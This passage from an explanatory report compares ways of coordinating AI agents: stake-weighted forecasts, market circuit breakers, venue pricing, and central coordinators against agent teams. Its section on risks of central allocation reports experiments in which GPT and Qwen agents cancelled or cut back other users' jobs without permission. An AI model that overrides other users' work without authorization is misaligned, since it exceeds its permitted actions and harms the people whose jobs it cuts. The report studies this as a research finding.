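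Honest reporting is still the best policy when errors are correlated, but the stakes can then give the wrong weights. Suppose many copies of one model share a signal that is right 75 percent of the time, and one independent agent has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The independent agent expects to score 0.79, against 0.81 for the copies, so it stakes nothing. Its signal is still useful, because the outcome the copies' signal favors is 87.5 percent likely if the two signals agree and only 56 percent likely if they disagree. The copies have no reason to stake anything either, since none of them can outscore the others. This happens because the scheme pays agents for being more accurate than the rest and doesn't reward them for adding information the rest lack.

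Averaging also loses information when errors are independent. If two agents have independent signals that are each right 75 percent of the time and the signals agree, the correct probability is 90 percent, but any weighted average of the agents' forecasts is 75 percent.

The scheme works well at identifying the one agent that has the relevant information. Luo and colleagues asked copies of a small medical model about research findings and gave only one copy the relevant abstract. With eight copies, an equally weighted forecast was right 67 percent of the time and the stake-weighted forecast 87 percent, about the same as the copy with the abstract achieved alone. When four different models answered without extra information, the stake-weighted forecast beat the best single model on medical exam questions, 81.2 percent to 79.8 percent, but not on a general-knowledge test.

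The operator may have to subsidize the payments by up to 0.5 per question, on the same scale as the scores, however many agents take part. The agents also need practice on questions with known answers to learn when to stake. Even after training, all four models lost a little on average on the general-knowledge test, although the loss was within the margin of error for two of them. Agents that were free to leave might stop playing.

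### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker stops all trading after a large fall in prices, giving agents time to reconsider once a run has started, which better weights and more varied models do not. According to MIAX (2026), an exchange operator, American markets stop for 15 minutes if prices fall by 7 percent, and again at 13 percent, unless it is nearly the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

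Price bands prevent an individual stock from trading too far from its recent price. American exchanges introduced them after the 2010 flash crash, when some shares traded at a cent. The SEC has approved bands for overnight trading, which the exchanges expect to start on December 6, 2026, according to their submission under the LULD ("limit up-limit down") Plan. The exchanges believe the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves, and the plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust them. But the exchanges run the plan, so this is not an independent assessment. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) reports that 74 percent of members polled wanted bands during all open hours, but questions whether halts would also be useful overnight.

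South Korea's circuit breakers have been triggered unusually often, halting trading in the stocks of the main KOSPI index at least eight times in the first seven months of 2026. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), falls of 8 and 15 percent each stop trading for 20 minutes, after which a ten-minute auction sets a single price, much as a batch auction does. A fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

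The exchange used the circuit breaker on July 28, and the next day the KOSPI fell by more than 8 percent again. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributes the second day's selling to doubts about technology companies' spending on AI. The short pause evidently did not remove investors' reasons for selling, but nobody can tell from these two days how far prices would have fallen without it.

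### Whether a nearby limit calms sellers

A limit can also bring selling forward. Suppose the market is down 6.5 percent and will halt at 7 percent. An investor who needs cash that day may sell at once rather than risk having to wait, and each sale brings the halt closer, which gives other investors more reason to sell. Their sales are strategic complements, like withdrawals from a fund. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the opposite case, called a cooling-off effect, traders slow down as the limit approaches.

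Studies of real markets have found both magnet effects, in which prices speed up towards a limit, and cooling-off effects. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work on daily price limits. One study of 345 Taiwanese stocks found a magnet effect at the upper limit, but only weak evidence of one at the lower limit. Another Taiwanese study found the effect at both limits, while a study of American Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) used intraday data and found a cooling-off effect that was stronger for falls than for rises. These results concern limits on individual securities, so they are only indirect evidence about market-wide halts.

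A simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and halts restrained falls about equally well when they had the same settings. But sell orders piled up at the price limit, and the limit worked less well if it covered a shorter time than traders took to cancel their orders. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. A halt of a few minutes or hours may do little about a crash that builds over several days.

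AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, since copies of one model can calculate the distance to the limit and all decide to sell at the same point. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a freeze on new orders greatly reduced the fall, but the agents had no information about the freeze and so could not sell ahead of it. If agents need four minutes to decide, a 15-minute halt would give them enough time to check a headline. The halt would not help if they all misread the headline again, and it would stop investors who urgently need cash from selling. It is uncertain whether even the five-second futures pause in 2010 ended the fall.

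### Venues that set prices

A venue can reduce crowding by charging more when it expects a crowd. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, turn the bar into a player that forecasts attendance and adjusts its discounts, while customers learn when to go. A large discount might overcrowd the bar, keep people away the following week and lead the bar to offer another discount. The paper contains no simulation or data, and it assumes without proof that learning on both sides settles down.

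Suppose 100 people value an uncrowded evening at amounts spread evenly from nothing to $10, and the bar has room for 60. A price of $4 attracts the 60 people who value the evening most, and nobody has to guess what the others will do. But an owner who has no costs and wants the most revenue will charge $5, earning $250 from 50 customers instead of $240 from 60. That leaves ten places empty, which people would have valued at about $45 in total. Polenakis and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of giving a venue market power.

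A fixed price can sort customers only if they value the evening differently. If 100 copies of one model all value an uncrowded evening at $7, a price of $4 affects them all the same way and can't determine which 60 should go. The bar could raise the price as places sell, but the agents would then in effect be taking turns, with later ones responding to earlier ones.

### One agent for everyone

A central scheduler with the authority to assign jobs to resources can prevent crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had to send a job to one of two resources without seeing the others' choices. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B two. After the agents learned that A had started working, all nine chose A in each of 24 runs with Claude Haiku, so each run completed only six jobs and left B idle. A central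 scheduler could have completed eight. If each agent had independently chosen A about three-quarters of the time, they would have completed about 7.4 on average.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It tested four settings with a shared resource. The table covers three of them and shows teams whose agents could exchange messages.

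| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of changes included in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

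In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or made group bookings, and one user had a special request. Coordinators honored the request about twice as often as teams did.

One computing scenario shows why a coordinator helps. Four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens of model output, but their jobs need 288 million. One researcher needs her tests for a decision on Monday, while another says her 90-million-token job can wait until Friday. Every job starts automatically, so unless someone stops the less urgent ones, the budget runs out and many jobs never finish. The coordinator receives all four requests at the start, whereas separate agents have to find out what the others need and agree on what to cut. Larger teams often did not try, and the share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

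Simultaneous moves explain only part of these results, because agents acted at the same time only in the group orders and bookings. In those tasks, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus, 73 percent of these reruns honored the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the check, even though no agent was put in charge.

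Clearer instructions also helped. Clinic teams using Opus succeeded 95 percent of the time when told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller. The coordinator succeeded 84 percent of the time, but without those instructions. In the computing setting, a team leader told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. These comparisons show that teams can improve a great deal, but they don't show that teams would beat an equally well-instructed coordinator.

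### What a central allocator puts at risk

A coordinator's failure affects everyone it serves. In the clinic, some separate agents running GPT-5.6 Terra stopped responding. At least 63 of the 1,045 urgent patients whose information arrived in pieces had calls go unanswered, and none of the 63 got an appointment in time. If a coordinator stopped responding, the same could happen to every later caller. Paliskara and colleagues excluded many runs in which a model provider's service failed, so their scores reflect little of this risk. In Kohli's simulation, a faulty provider did more than five times as much damage when it served 80 percent of agents as when it served 10 percent, which gives a rough idea of the size of the risk.

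A better total can also leave some users worse off. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission between four and seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. A coordinator has the authority to make the same cuts, but it relies on users to describe their needs honestly, as the scripted users in these experiments did. Real users who learned that urgent jobs went first would have a reason to call all their jobs urgent.

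Central control also loses the benefit of independent judgment if the coordinator relies on its own view. A majority of many agents with independent signals is much more reliable than any one of them. A coordinator can keep that advantage by collecting the agents' separate estimates before it decides. These estimates matter less for assigning appointments or computing time than for judging what a share is worth. The coordinator can look up how much capacity is available.
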